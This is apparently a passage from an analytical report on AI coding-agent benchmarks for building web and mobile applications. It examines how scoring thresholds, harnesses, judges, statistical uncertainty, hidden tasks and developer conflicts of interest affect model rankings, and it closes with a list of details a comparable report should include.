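| At least 90% of the workflow's steps (Vibe Code Bench) | 9/10 | Pass |

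*WebRISE* gives the faulty requirement no credit, even though two of its three checks pass.

The gap between two models on MiniAppBench can change with the threshold, and so can their order. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 9.1 points at a threshold of 0.6, by 4.4 points at 0.8 and by 12.3 points at 0.9. Gemini 3 Flash beat GLM-4.7 by 6 points at 0.6 but was slightly behind at 0.8. Saying that one model is four points better than another therefore means little without the threshold.

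On GLM-4.7's applications, with a threshold of 0.8, the average of the three scores agreed with human experts in 73.4% of cases, compared with 94.5% for the minimum rule. The average is never lower than the minimum, so the additional errors must be applications that the average passed and the experts rejected.

WebCraftBench's z-scores are also hard to compare because they depend on which other models are tested. A model with a usability score of 60.1, the average of the 17 models, has a z-score of 0. If three more models with the same usability score as Claude Opus 5 were added, the average would rise to 61.5 and the z-score for 60.1 would fall to about −0.24. Liu and colleagues warn against comparing z-scores across different groups of models, and suggest that later versions could keep the mean and standard deviation fixed.

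### React against plain HTML

Cookie-Bench shows how much the generation harness can matter when the requests and the evaluator stay the same. Yang and colleagues tested 13 models in both React and plain HTML. These are the overall scores for six of them:

| Model | React | HTML | Change from React to HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 73.5 | +8.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.9 | 72.6 | +4.7 |
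| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3 | 84.2 | +0.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.2 | 76.1 | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0 | 78.9 | −1.1 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 76.3 | 73.9 | −2.4 |

MiMo-V2-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 11.4 points in the React version of the benchmark but by only 0.4 points in the HTML version. Nine of the 13 models scored higher in HTML, even though they had tools only in the React version. The React version cost 2.5 to 3.5 times as much to run. For Claude Opus 4.6, the whole benchmark cost $803 in React and $315 in HTML.

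The harness can change which tasks look difficult. In React, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher on static pages than on interactive ones (76.4 vs. 72.1), but in HTML it scored lower on static pages (67.9 vs. 76.8).

Yang and colleagues interpret a small difference between a model's scores on the HTML and React versions as a sign that the model is good at software architecture. That may be right, but the React version also tests how well a model uses tools over many steps, and a model that does badly at this could still know React well.

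Some of the differences may also come from the test infrastructure, which caused all the installation failures in HTML and most of the failures in React. Evaluator timeouts affected about 6.8% of the HTML applications. Of the 37 React failures caused by faulty syntax, 35 came from Gemini models, which mishandled backslashes in JavaScript text.

These failures can explain only part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 8.6-point gain. More than 94.9% of every model's React applications ran. Even if all the others scored zero, they would have lowered Gemini's React score by at most about 3.5 points, so at least 5 points of the gain must have another cause.

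The effect on the HTML scores could be larger. If the timeouts counted as zero, they lowered an average score by about five points, more than the gap between most neighboring models in the ranking. They could also change the ranking, because slow or complicated pages are probably more likely to time out, and some models build more of them than others. A benchmark can avoid the problem by repeating failed installations or by excluding those it can trace to its own software.

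### How much of a gap is luck

A benchmark uses a sample of all the applications that people might request, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. Tran and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with the standard error:

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of applications (50) and $s$ is the standard deviation of the model's scores on them. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 61.77% with a standard error of 4.71 points, so $s$ is about 33 points. It is this large because many applications by the top models either pass or fail nearly all their workflows.

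Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 57.57% and a standard error of 4.37. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{4.71^2 + 4.37^2} \approx 6.4$$

The difference is 4.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +17, so it is unclear from these data which model is better.

Treating the results as independent is too pessimistic, because both models built the same 50 applications. Both did well on the easy ones (82% and 73%) and badly on the hard ones (13% and 21%). A paired analysis takes one model's score away from the other's for each application, which removes the variation they share. If $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across applications, the standard error becomes

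$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r \cdot SE_A \cdot SE_B}$$

If paired scores have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference falls from 6.4 to 4.1 points. The 4.2-point difference would still not be statistically significant unless the correlation were at least about 0.9. A larger benchmark would help more. Detecting a difference of this size takes about 180 applications in a paired analysis with a correlation of 0.6, and about 450 in an unpaired one.

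MiniAppBench's 500 tasks give smaller standard errors, about 2.2 points each for GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The two models' scores are nearly tied, but in an unpaired comparison, either model could still be up to 6 points better than the other.

A model's score can also change when it builds the same application again. Tran and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro build six applications five times each, and the average score was 19.4%. They also scored one fixed set of its applications for the same six specifications five times, and the average was 37.6%. Testing only that set would have given almost twice the model's usual score. These differences shrink as the number of tasks grows. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 build 200 of their applications five times, the pass rate stayed between 46.0% and 49.0%.

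Standard errors don't include systematic errors by the judge, and a larger sample doesn't correct them.

### Two rankings that mostly agree

Some application benchmarks do agree with each other. Liu and colleagues compared their WebCraftBench ranking with Code Arena's web ranking of 10 September 2026. For the 17 models in both, the rank correlation was 0.890. The formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

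where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. A correlation of 0.890 with 17 models means that the squared differences add up to 90, so a typical model is about two places higher or lower in one ranking than in the other.

This is good evidence that WebCraftBench can sort models into the same broad groups as Code Arena's voters. It is more convincing because fifteen of the models ran in different harnesses, Claude Code for WebCraftBench and Arena's own for Code Arena, and some also had different reasoning settings.

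Both rankings cover models of widely varying strength, which raises the correlation, so it is much less informative about models that are close together. A difference of two places between the rankings is enough to reverse the order of many neighboring models.

WebCraftBench's agreement with Code Arena doesn't show that all the exploring and checking in WebCraftBench was necessary. Ranking the 17 models only by their aesthetics scores, which come from screenshots, gives a correlation of 0.93 with WebCraftBench's overall ranking. Part of that correlation is automatic, since aesthetics makes up a third of the overall score. Still, a ranking based on screenshots might have matched Code Arena about as well as the full benchmark did. Liu and colleagues could test this by calculating the correlation with Code Arena separately for aesthetics, usability and requirements.

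WebCraftBench and Code Arena have similar requests, because WebCraftBench's come from Tencent's internal copy of Code Arena. We therefore can't tell from their agreement whether either ranking would hold for applications with accounts and databases. Code Arena records preferences, so a high correlation with it doesn't mean that the preferred applications work.

### Hidden tasks and developers that rank their own models

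The most direct way to compare two benchmarks would be to run the same models on both, but hidden data often prevents this. Liu and colleagues keep WebCraftBench's requests and code private, so nobody outside Tencent can add GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to the ranking or test how a different judge or harness would affect the results.

Benchmark developers can hide their tasks and still allow some checks. Tran and colleagues hold out their test set but have published their modified harness, the applications the models built, and records of the models' build process. Other researchers could examine those applications for faults that the original workflows missed.

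MiniAppBench lets outsiders submit applications for scoring on the 400 tasks with hidden notes, but its official results table covers all 500 tasks, so even two MiniAppBench scores may not cover the same tasks. Each user can submit at most once a day, which makes it harder but not impossible to tune a model to the judge. The best of GPT-5.2's five attempts at 200 tasks was 1.3 points above its average, so a developer who submitted several attempts and advertised the best one could gain about a point by luck.

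Hidden data is a bigger problem when the benchmark's developer also has a model in the ranking. Tencent developed WebCraftBench and chose its requests, criteria, judge and weights. Its own Hy4 preview and Hy3 models came fifth and twelfth out of 17. Tencent may also have trained its models on similar requests, since the training requests and the benchmark's requests could come from the same internal service. Liu and colleagues don't say whether it did.

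The published results contain some evidence against favoritism toward Tencent's model, Hy4 preview. When Gemini replaced Claude as the judge, Hy4 preview fell only from fifth to sixth. The weights don't seem to favor it either. If all five z-scores (aesthetics, usability, and functional, content and visual requirements) had the same weight, Hy4 preview would rise to third place and GPT-5.6 Sol would fall from second to seventh.

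This calculation also shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of method, which has no correct answer. The models in places three to seven have overall scores between 0.97 and 0.75, so modest changes to the method can reorder them.

Baidu's researchers ranked 13 models on Cookie-Bench and included none of Baidu's own, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But a company can still benefit from a benchmark that makes a competitor look weak. Publishing the tasks after a fixed period, or having an outside group run the final evaluation, would reduce the conflict further.

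### What a comparable report must state

Google reports the results of its Android development benchmark more fully than most benchmark publishers do. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) lists each model with its agent. In November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 with Claude Code passed 40.0% of 30 tasks, with a confidence interval from 24% to 56%. The completion rate, which measures how close each attempt came to a full solution, was 80.9%, and a full run cost about $1,575.

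In the September edition from Android Developers, GPT-6 Astra with Codex had a pass rate of 28.0% and a completion rate of 82.2%, and its run cost $376. The pass rates alone put Claude far ahead, but the two came equally close to finishing their tasks, their confidence intervals overlap, and Claude's run cost four times as much.

For an application benchmark, a score needs at least the following details before anyone can compare it with another:

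- The benchmark's version, the set of tasks, and whether models could have seen them in training.
- The model's exact version and reasoning setting.
- The harness, including its tools, required framework, time limit and whether the model could see its pages.
- The judge's exact version, what evidence it received, and how often it agreed with people on similar applications.
- The rule that turns checks into a score, with every threshold and weight.
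- The number of attempts per task, and whether the score is an average or the best attempt.
- How many applications failed because of the test infrastructure, and how the benchmark counted them.
- A standard error for each score, and a paired comparison for models that are close.
- Any financial interest that the organizers have in the ranked models.

Publishing the results for every task and check would be even more useful than a longer description. Readers could then score the same applications by a minimum, an average or a 90% rule, leave out the infrastructure failures and do the paired comparison themselves. They could also pick out the tasks most like their own. Someone who needs a company tool with several user roles would see that GLM-5 scored 10.1% on that kind of application before relying on its 61.80% for mini-applications.
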